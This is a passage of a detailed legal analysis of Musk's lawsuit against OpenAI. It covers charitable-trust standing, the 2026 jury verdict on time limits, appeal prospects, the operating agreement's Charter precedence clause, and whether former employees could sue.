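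Gonzalez Rogers thought *Pinkert* was different because the appeals court had found that fees did not affect Pinkert's right to advise on grants. Musk was relying on his own right to advise, which he had used to send money to OpenAI, and he was suing the recipient for breaking the terms of the gift. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had also distinguished the case from *L.B. Research* because Pinkert's gift carried no restriction. Gonzalez Rogers added that the opposite ruling would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

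Her reasoning answers *Pinkert*, but it does not fully answer two other arguments OpenAI made. First, OpenAI argued that if the grants did create a trust, the settlors were YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity, because they owned the money when it went to OpenAI. She replied in a footnote that Musk was the settlor because he created the trust, which is the point OpenAI disputed. Second, OpenAI argued that Musk had no power to make the funds attach conditions to their grants, and that there was no evidence they had done so. If his payments into the funds were unconditional, any condition must have come from his dealings with OpenAI's founders, and it is unclear how those dealings could restrict money that belonged to Vanguard or Fidelity. A donor who wants enforceable conditions would be safer giving directly to the charity and putting the terms in writing.

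### Whether the gifts had a specific purpose

OpenAI argued that Musk had placed no restriction on his gifts beyond those that apply to every donation it receives. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them but had not objected. When his lawyers had to identify restrictions, they cited the certificate of incorporation, the Charter and other public documents. According to OpenAI, such documents describe a charity's general purposes, so they could not show that Musk had given his money for a specific purpose.

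Musk said in his deposition that he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether he had, which was enough to require a trial. She also rejected OpenAI's view that a restriction has to add something to the charity's existing mission. She noted that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though the hospital already does research. Similarly, a donor to a nonprofit, open-source lab could make it a term of the gift that the lab remain nonprofit and open source.

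She gave Musk less than he had asked for. His lawyers had argued that the rule about general gifts applies only to members of the public and not to a charity's founders. She called that argument "novel, and unsupported".

The hospital comparison is imperfect. A hospital does many things besides research, so a restriction to research limits how it can spend the money. It is harder to see how a term that repeats the recipient's purpose limits anything. The best answer is that a charity can change its purpose, as OpenAI's directors did in April 2020 when they removed the reference to open source from the certificate. If Musk's gifts were subject to a trust with an open-source term, the amendment would not have released OpenAI from that term as far as his money was concerned, so the trust could have given him more protection than the certificate did.

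### The solicitation statute

Musk had another argument that a trust existed, which depended less on his own intentions. Under section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, a charity's acceptance of contributions creates a charitable trust and a duty to use the money for the declared purposes for which the charity sought it. Musk could therefore have relied on what OpenAI said when it asked for money, even if his own emails were vague.

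OpenAI gave two reasons why the section did not help Musk. First, the legislature described it as a statement of existing trust law, so it gave no new group of people the right to sue. OpenAI cited federal decisions from 2004 and 2016 that left its enforcement to the attorney general. Second, the fundraising rules apply to appeals to the public, not to appeals within a charity's own membership. To support a claim on the nonprofit's behalf, Musk had sworn that he was a member of OpenAI until he resigned from the board in February 2018. OpenAI said it had not asked him for money after that.

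Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the section in her January order. She had already found standing on other grounds, so she did not need to decide who could enforce it. Both sides later filed trial briefs on whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" the donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute*.

The wording of this section fits the Charter better than ordinary trust law does. If OpenAI used the Charter to raise money from the public after April 2018, the Charter would be good evidence of OpenAI's declared purposes. Under OpenAI's reading of the section, donors still could not sue, so the attorney general would have to make that argument.

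### What a win would have enforced

The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether the trust existed. If he had won, the trust's terms would have come from the emails and the purpose stated in 2015. Neither of the two terms he described in his deposition is a promise in the Charter.

Parts of the Charter did appear in his pleadings. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk described the breach of trust by referring to eleven terms from his contract claim. Three of them, on undue concentrations of power, security concerns as a reason for secrecy, and conflicts of interest, quote an exhibit whose wording matches the Charter. The conflicts term includes the word "assiduously", so Musk seems to have been quoting the draft Altman sent him. The stop-and-assist clause is not among the eleven.

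The January order also contains the word "charter", but it does not make the Charter part of the trust. Gonzalez Rogers used the word when summarising OpenAI's argument that Musk had given money for general purposes "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission". She did not define it, and she may have meant the Charter, since OpenAI's motion had cited the certificate and the Charter as separate exhibits. But OpenAI also quoted a Connecticut decision in which "charter" means a founding document, and the certificate fits the facts better because most of Musk's gifts came before the Charter existed. Either way, she was summarising OpenAI's argument, which she rejected at that stage.

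The same ambiguity arose again three weeks before the trial. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) asked for an order making the nonprofit and any for-profit successor honour "the original charter commitments on which the charity was founded". He listed these as safety-first development, open research and AI for the broad benefit of humanity. Since he was describing the founding, he can't have meant the 2018 Charter. He wanted the court to keep control over any product release or fundraising that affected those commitments, and to punish violations as contempt. He also asked it to remove Altman and Brockman, order their gains returned to the charity and undo the restructuring.

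Such an order would have been far stronger than anything in the Charter, and some of it would have overlapped with the Charter's aims. But Musk might not have got it even if he had won. OpenAI (2026) objected that the judge had already ruled that he could not pursue remedies on the nonprofit's behalf. He could have replied that a donor who sues over a trust is asking the court to enforce the trust's purpose, as the donor did in *L.B. Research*. The judge would then have had to decide how far a trust over $38 million extended to a company worth hundreds of billions.

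Only the payments Musk made from April 2018 onwards could have been subject to the Charter's terms. By the complaint's figures, these came to $8.7 million, about a fifth of what he says he gave. They went towards rent, and there is no sign that he made them on condition that OpenAI keep the Charter's promises. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that any trust had ended when the payments stopped, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. That argument makes more sense for rent than for an endowed professorship, which continues after the donor's last payment.

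Suppose another donor had done what Musk did not and given OpenAI $1 million in 2019 with a letter saying the money was for safety research under the Charter. If OpenAI had accepted those terms, then under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning the donor could in principle sue if it spent the money on advertising. A trust suits a promise about research because a court can check how the charity spent the money. It suits the stop-and-assist clause less well, because that clause concerns how the whole company behaves towards a rival. A court could stop OpenAI from spending the $1 million on competing with that rival, but the trust would not cover the rest of its budget.

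## The 2026 trial and the time limit that decided it

Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Over three weeks a nine-person jury heard more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case.

### The claims and the remedies

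In a court filing on 10 April, OpenAI (2026) listed four of Musk's original 26 claims as still heading for trial against the OpenAI defendants: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Constructive fraud means misleading someone to whom one owes a duty of trust, even unintentionally. Musk dropped both fraud claims before the trial began. Microsoft faced a separate claim of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

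The unjust enrichment claim had survived a challenge in January. OpenAI argued that a donor cannot recover money without having expected payment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this because the requirement applies to people who provide services, and Musk was suing over his gifts.

Musk changed his mind about remedies three weeks before the trial. In January he had asked only for money for himself. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. The claim came to $134 billion, including Microsoft's gains, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026).

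That plan conflicted with the lawsuit's aim of rescuing a charity, since much of the money would have come from the charity. On 7 April Musk dropped it and asked the court to send the gains to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and grant the other orders he wanted against OpenAI. OpenAI objected that he had never pleaded most of this. It also pointed out that under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. This second objection was a good one, since California's attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited in which courts removed directors.

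Musk's request to undo the recapitalization had a different weakness. David Schizer, his expert on nonprofit law, had said under oath that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had also told the judge that the attorneys general's role in OpenAI's current structure had nothing to do with the case.

Ten days before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases, one on liability and one on remedies, as the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported. The jury would take part only in the liability phase, as an adviser. She had already ruled that Musk's claim for restitution was equitable, and the U.S. Constitution guarantees a jury in federal suits for damages but not for equitable relief. A judge may still ask an advisory jury for its view of the facts, but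 she makes the binding findings herself.

### Each side's case

Musk testified first. "It is not okay to steal a charity, that's my view," he told the jurors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026).

Musk's lawyers used text messages from 2015 as evidence that his gifts had come with conditions. Altman had asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk had replied that they should settle governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman told him he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes both exchanges. They are better evidence than the 2016 emails because they show Musk raising his concern before he paid. But a request to settle governance does not set a specific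 condition on the gifts, and neither exchange mentions open source.

To prove the breach, Musk relied mainly on the January 2023 deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion and received wider rights to OpenAI's technology. His lawyers added that Brockman held a stake worth about $30 billion, and that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies that had signed large contracts with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and Cerebras. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos.

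Musk also had Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI had handed over during the litigation. In November 2017, shortly after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they turned it into a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. These entries would have mattered most to the fraud claims. After dropping those claims, Musk used the journal mainly to attack Brockman's honesty.

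OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted control of the company, left when he did not get it, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. They said that he had given the money for general purposes and that OpenAI had spent it years ago. They also argued that no one had stolen the charity, because it held a stake in the business worth about $200 billion.

The judge's jury instructions helped OpenAI on the question of whether a gift for a general purpose can create a trust. In January she had accepted that a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates one. Her example for jurors, as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), was narrower, a gift for research "on a particular disease". A gift to an AI lab on condition that it stay open and nonprofit is closer to the January example.

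Microsoft's lawyers said their client had checked before investing and found no conditions on Musk's gifts. OpenAI had also stated in each of its investment agreements that it was breaking no obligation to anyone else. Musk countered with a March 2018 email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Scott had learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture and wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew.

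The Charter had little to do with the conditions Musk claimed to have put on his gifts, and its section on long-term safety would have been hard to introduce as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, and she did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a court might one day try a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

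### Three cut-off dates

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. It protects defendants from answering for events that witnesses have forgotten, and it discourages people from saving a claim to use later. Musk had three deadlines to meet because he brought different kinds of claims and added Microsoft later.

| Claim | Defendants | Time allowed | Suit filed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
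| Breach of charitable trust | The nonprofit, Altman, Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, and the PBC | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

The period normally starts when the last element of the claim occurs, which is usually the harm. Under California's discovery rule, it starts later if the plaintiff had no reason to know of the claim. The judge therefore told jurors to ask whether Musk knew, or should have known, before each cut-off that he had a claim. He did not need to have known everything, because in California a person who suspects wrongdoing has to investigate, and the law treats them as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have found.

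The unjust enrichment claim had the shorter limit because Musk's lawyers said at a hearing in January that it rested on an implied agreement, not on fraud. California allows two years to sue over obligations that are not in writing and three years for fraud.

He also lost some time by withdrawing his first lawsuit, but probably not enough to matter. If he had sued for breach of trust on 29 February 2024, when he first went to court, the cut-off would have been the end of February 2021. Only one of the events that OpenAI and Microsoft relied on, Microsoft's second investment in March 2021, falls between that date and the actual cut-off.

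### What Musk knew before August 2021

Musk testified before the trial that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments that year. This is weaker evidence of notice than it sounds, because OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit and there was no breach to sue over. Altman and Brockman then reassured him, and he kept paying OpenAI's rent.

On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the new for-profit company, and on 6 March 2019 he sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk did not reply to either. On 11 March, after the news came out, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had "no financial interest" in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so he knew by then that the arm existed. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion.

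A donor could know about the subsidiary without knowing about a breach. Charities often own businesses, and a donor could reasonably accept one that existed to fund the charity's work. Musk said he had seen the first two Microsoft deals this way.

He had more trouble explaining a public comment from September 2020, the month of his last payment to OpenAI. After reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If open source was a condition of his gifts, he was describing a breach of it more than ten months before the earliest cut-off. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to the comment repeatedly.

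Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not disclosed the important facts. It had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into the for-profit. Its cap on investors' returns was so high that the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after they had passed $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact. Altman did tell Musk in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". Musk said he understood the truth only when the $10 billion deal became public in January 2023. Law360 dated his realisation to late 2022, which would also have made his suit timely.

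Musk had a fair point about the secrecy, which was enough to get him to trial. When OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial, Gonzalez Rogers had to read the evidence in his favour, and she held that a jury should decide what he ought to have known. Jurors could weigh the evidence for themselves, including that Musk had ignored two documents about the new company and that Shivon Zilis, who worked for him, had sat on OpenAI's board. Musk had also called OpenAI "captured", which gave him, as a rich donor, reason to ask where the charity's assets had gone.

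The time limit also forced Musk to argue against some of his best evidence. The transfer of staff and technology looks like the clearest breach of a promise to remain a nonprofit, but it followed the creation of the for-profit, years before the cut-off. To sue in time, he had to say that the 2019 and 2021 deals had been acceptable and that the 2023 deal was, in Molo's words to the jury, a "horse of a different color". The 2023 deal was much larger. It let Microsoft redeem up to $60 billion, compared with $20 billion under the first deal, and the $60 billion limit would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. But all three deals exchanged capital and computing for a share of profits and rights in the technology, so a juror could easily see the third as similar to the first two.

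OpenAI and Microsoft were also in an awkward position, because they had to persuade the jury that Musk should have known about a claim they said never existed.

### The verdict of 18 May

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limits. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors unanimously found that the trust and unjust enrichment claims were both too late. Under the form's instructions, they then had to skip the remaining questions.

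Gonzalez Rogers started on remedies while the jury was still deliberating. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour on the morning of 18 May when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had finished, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She said a short written ruling would follow.

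The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, and therefore whether OpenAI had broken one. It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly or whether Microsoft had helped them. It also did not decide two further defences: laches, which bars a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant, and the argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival.

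Both sides nevertheless claimed more than the jury had found. Musk wrote that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The jurors did not find that anyone had stolen anything, and they could decide that a claim of this kind came too late without deciding whether it had merit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts". The jury did reject Musk's account of when he learned the truth, but it made no finding about his account of the founding. Some reports also went too far. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. In fact, the cut-off was August 2021, the jurors may have decided only that he should have known, and OpenAI, Inc. has been a nonprofit throughout.

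*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an article on the University of Western Australia's website, concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the purposes of nonprofits. That is fair, though much of the difficulty in this case came from Musk's delay. The finding concerned what Musk knew, so it does not settle whether another donor would be too late, since the time limit would run separately for them. California's attorney general has longer than Musk had, because section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows ten years for actions to enforce a charitable trust. Someone with standing to enforce the stop-and-assist clause would also be in time if OpenAI broke it and they sued promptly.

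### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo also said he planned to appeal. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) described an announcement, not a filing.

Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she called it a factual question when the time limit ran out and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Because the jury was advisory, the Ninth Circuit would be reviewing the judge's own findings, and it would set them aside only for clear error.

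Musk would do better to look for a mistake of law, which an appeals court decides for itself. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in January for the discovery rule, the California Supreme Court also held that when a defendant repeatedly breaches a continuing duty, each breach can have its own limitation period. Musk could argue that the 2023 deal was a new breach of a continuing trust, so he sued over it in time even if he was too late for the earlier deals. OpenAI would reply that the deal was a further step in a change he already knew about. Musk could probably make his argument on appeal only if his lawyers had raised it at trial.

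Musk may also have to wait to appeal. In April 2025 the judge had divided the lawsuit into two parts, and the trial dealt only with the first. The second contained nine other claims, most of them under antitrust law, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects. A party in federal court generally can't appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate final judgment on some of them. The losing side has 30 days after a final judgment to file a notice of appeal.

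If Musk won the appeal, the case would most likely return to Oakland, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI broke it. But OpenAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the judgment on another ground, such as its argument that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. Because that is a question of state law, the Ninth Circuit could ask the California Supreme Court to answer it.

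## The operating agreement and the promises made to employees

Musk sued over messages and gifts that mostly predate the Charter. OpenAI put the Charter into signed contracts in 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money. People who invested in the company or received a stake in it as pay agreed in writing that the Charter came ahead of their returns. Musk was not one of them, so he could not rely on those contracts. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees who had worked under that arrangement tried to support his case.

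### The precedence clause

The owners of a Delaware limited liability company, called members, govern it through a contract called the operating agreement. It sets out who manages the company, who receives the profits and what duties the managers owe. Delaware gives members a lot of freedom in writing it. They can expand, restrict or remove their managers' fiduciary duties, as long as they keep the basic obligation to deal with each other in good faith. A corporation, by contrast, cannot cancel its directors' duty of loyalty to stockholders. OpenAI's first for-profit was a limited partnership, and its partnership agreement served the same purpose under similar rules.

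OpenAI used this freedom to put the Charter ahead of financial returns. When it announced the partnership on 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation is to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

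Aestas, a company through which employees held their equity, put a similar notice on the first page of its agreement of 10 April 2023. Under that notice, the company's duty to the mission and to the "principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything. In a follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the same clause from the operating agreement of OpenAI's main commercial company. The full agreement was not public.

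The clause was most useful for protecting the company's managers. Investors can ordinarily object when managers give up profit to help a competitor, but OpenAI's investors had accepted in advance that the Charter might require it. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI applied this to the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, writing that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors".

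It would have been harder to use the clause to force OpenAI to follow the Charter. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI had created a contractual duty to advance the mission and the Charter above all else. The word "duty" and the 2019 phrase about a fiduciary obligation support that reading. But the clause mainly ranks one obligation above another, so a manager who neglected the Charter through carelessness rather than for profit would not clearly have breached it. The clause also refers to the Charter's "principles", not to every sentence in it. A court would probably have counted the stop-and-assist commitment as a principle, because the Charter introduces it as one.

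### Who could enforce it

The parties to the Aestas agreement were its members and its manager, a company called OpenAI GP. Altman signed for OpenAI GP as its chief executive, and for the members under a power of attorney that OpenAI GP held.

The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP and used it to manage the business, so the nonprofit's board could order the company to follow the Charter, and replace anyone who refused, without a lawsuit. If the board failed to enforce the Charter, an attorney general could act against it, since its members owed duties to the nonprofit's purpose. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and signed the May 2025 letter, told Lawfare that the company was "legally required" to put its charitable purpose ahead of shareholders and that the attorney general could take it to court if it did not.

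The Charter had legal force, but only through the board. If the directors misread or lost interest in the Charter, the people below them had few ways to enforce it.

An investor was a party to the contract and could in theory have sued. Delaware law lets a member sue on an LLC's behalf when the managers refuse to. But any money recovered normally goes to the company, and a company that breaks the Charter to earn more has not lost money. The investor would have needed a court order requiring the company to earn less, which few investors would pay lawyers to seek.

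Employees' jobs did not make them parties to the operating agreement, but their equity connected them to it. They held units either in Aestas or in Aestas Management Company, which owned part of Aestas. When they left, the company could treat them as having withdrawn, which turned a member into an "assignee". An assignee kept a right to payments but had no vote and no access to the company's records, apart from a right to pay an outside accountant once a year to check those payments. The agreement also took away the rights that Delaware law gives to members. The Delaware statute allows an assignee to sue on a company's behalf, so a court might have had to decide whether this wording waived that right too. Former employees were the most willing to complain in public, but they had the weakest claim under the contract.

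Rivals and the public, including any competitor OpenAI had promised to assist, had no claim unless the operating agreement gave them one. Delaware allows members to write rights for outsiders into an operating agreement, but nobody has pointed to such a term in OpenAI's.

### November 2023 and October 2025

No one is known to have gone to court over the precedence clause. OpenAI's board came closest to testing the arrangement in November 2023, when it removed Altman.

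Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove him, explained her reasons in a deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the 2026 trial. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. By 2023 she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors acted on these concerns about honesty and oversight through their ordinary power to dismiss a chief executive, so they did not need the clause. The clause would have mattered if an investor had sued them for destroying the value of the business. Press reports at the time said some investors were considering a suit, but none followed.

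Pressure from OpenAI's staff reversed the decision to fire Altman. Most of them signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. McCauley resigned from the board. According to OpenAI, all of its staff had signed paperwork putting the Charter ahead of their equity. Many of them may have thought Altman's return served the mission better, and the paperwork gave nobody a way to settle whether it did.

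The clause lost its role on 28 October 2025, when the for-profit became a corporation with its own certificate. Not For Private Gain concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that profit now ranks below the mission only in decisions about safety and security. The promise in the California memorandum that the PBC will publish the Charter is a different kind of commitment from a contract that every investor signs.

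### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, six months before that outcome, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. On 11 April a group of former employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's case. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments.

NBC San Diego named the group's twelve members: Rosemary Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, Todor Markov, Steven Adler, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Carroll Wainwright, William Saunders, Jeffrey Wu, Richard Ngo and Girish Sastry. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, some as research or policy leads and others as technical staff. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them and filed the motion (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).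 Eugene Volokh, another law professor, disclosed on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that he acted as local counsel.

Former OpenAI employees opposed the requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss Musk's suit, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). Markov wrote on X that their opposition was not support for Musk personally and had "everything to do with the public interest".

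The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* gives the fullest press account of their argument. The group said OpenAI had used the Charter and the nonprofit's control to recruit people, especially those worried about AI safety. Some of them had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI honest. They also pointed to Altman's May 2023 testimony to the U.S. Senate that OpenAI had capped the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity.

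Their main legal point was that the Charter could not work without nonprofit control. If shareholders ran the business, they wrote, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the stop-and-assist clause, because shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up" with a rival that was close to AGI. This follows from how the operating agreement worked. The board answered only to the mission and investors had signed away their objections, so the board could stop competing. A board that also owed duties to shareholders would find that much harder. But this argument about incentives only gives reason to expect that OpenAI would break the promise in the future, and does not show that it had done so by 2025.

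The group also wrote that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". This was a moral complaint, though its wording sounds legal, and the group did not ask the judge to enforce any right of its own.

Markov, a former researcher, wrote in a sworn statement attached to the brief that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality terms to keep equity they had already earned. He wrote that Altman had denied knowing about terms that were in documents he had signed, and concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity". He called the Charter a smokescreen that served "to attract and retain idealistic talent" and put no real check on the company.

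His statement fits awkwardly with the rest of the brief, because if the Charter never constrained OpenAI, ending nonprofit control would not remove a constraint. The legal claims would also differ, since a person who says the Charter was a real commitment would sue to enforce a promise, while a person who says it was bait would sue for deception.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the nonprofit was not going anywhere and that the mission would stay the same. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was only adopting the corporate form that Anthropic and xAI already used, and that some of the signatories now worked at Anthropic. This did not answer the former employees' concern in the brief about who would control the business. OpenAI's plan at that time would have taken control from the nonprofit, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on 5 May.

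### What the court did with it

By then Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused the brief. She wrote in a footnote to her 1 May order that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues in the motions she had to decide.

The judge refused the former employees' brief for reasons unrelated to whether they were right. At that stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, so further facts from outsiders would not help her decide. Accepting them would also have put evidence on the record from people OpenAI's lawyers had not questioned. Since she never admitted the brief, none of her rulings relied on it.

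A year later, the jury heard some of what the group had to say when Musk's lawyers called Campbell, one of the twelve, as a witness on 7 May 2026. She testified that OpenAI's mission had attracted her to the company and that it had become more focused on products while she was there. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI. Without such work, she said, it would be "difficult to achieve the mission". Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, she agreed that developing commercial AI takes huge amounts of computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The jury never got as far as weighing this evidence.

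### Whether an employee could sue on the Charter

An employee would have an advantage over Musk in showing reliance on OpenAI's public statements. In the same order of 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because he had not relied on those statements. He had agreed to fund the lab before OpenAI published them, and he had helped to write them. Someone who joined in 2019 after reading the Charter could truthfully say that OpenAI wrote it, published it and used it to persuade them to join.

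Promissory estoppel is the obvious claim for an employee who relied on the Charter, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement would be better evidence than the Charter alone. OpenAI described itself in the announcement as committed to the mission "legally and personally", and stated as a fact that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. A job applicant could reasonably take that more seriously than a list of principles. But OpenAI also wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes", and its lawyers would rely on that line in its defense.

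The employee would then have to show that OpenAI broke the promise. That looked easier in April 2025 than it does now, because the nonprofit still appoints the PBC's directors and OpenAI can say that the nonprofit kept control. The promise to assist a rival applies only under a certain condition, and nobody has shown that any rival has met it.

Proving a loss may be the hardest part. California courts do compensate people who give up work because of a broken promise. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man quit his job to accept an offer that was then withdrawn, and an appeal court allowed him to claim the future wages he would have earned at his old job. OpenAI's early employees did get the jobs they accepted, and many also got equity that became extremely valuable. A researcher who chose OpenAI over Google in 2019 may well have ended up richer. The employees' complaint is that they spent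 years building something they would not have chosen to build, and courts have no standard way to measure that loss in money.

A fraud claim would fit Markov's account. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in her order, the California Supreme Court held that an employee can sue an employer who lured him into a job with promises it never meant to keep. Andrew Lazar had moved from New York to Los Angeles after a company gave him assurances about pay and job security. An OpenAI employee would have to prove that the company's leaders did not intend to keep their promise when they made it. Markov's evidence concerned what Altman knew about exit paperwork, which falls short of showing that the leaders had no intention of following the Charter in 2018.

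### Why none is known to have sued

No current or former employee is known to have sued OpenAI over the Charter, probably in large part because of the paperwork for leaving the company. Under the Aestas agreement, departing employees who did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost all their units, including those they had already earned. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff covered claims over "promises", breach of contract, misrepresentation and fraud, including claims the employee did not know about. It also replaced all earlier agreements and understandings between the employee and OpenAI, with exceptions for confidentiality and inventions. The release was void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

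After the press reported on these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI then began releasing most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. This release did not by itself restore the legal claims they had signed away.

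The release covered only conduct up to the date of signing, and the Aestas agreement did not allow the company to demand more. Someone who left in early 2024 could therefore argue that the release did not bar a claim about the 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI would answer that the promise was older than the release, and that the employee had given it up along with everything else.

The release also sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco and made the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so a former employee bringing a claim alone against a very large company would be taking a serious financial risk. Because arbitration is private, a claim could have been made and settled without the public knowing.

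Current employees have not signed an exit release, but they had another reason to hesitate before suing over the Charter. Under the Aestas agreement as it stood in 2023, the company could remove a member if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and it could then cancel all their units. An employee would have had to consider whether a lawsuit would meet that standard.

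Kokotajlo, another of the twelve, left in 2024 without signing the exit terms, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. The release would therefore not prevent him from suing. But if he won on promissory estoppel, he would most likely recover lost earnings, and he had already shown that he was willing to give up a great deal of money. He and the other signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, and an employee's lawsuit was a poor way to achieve that.

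## What attorneys general can enforce and what they were asked to do

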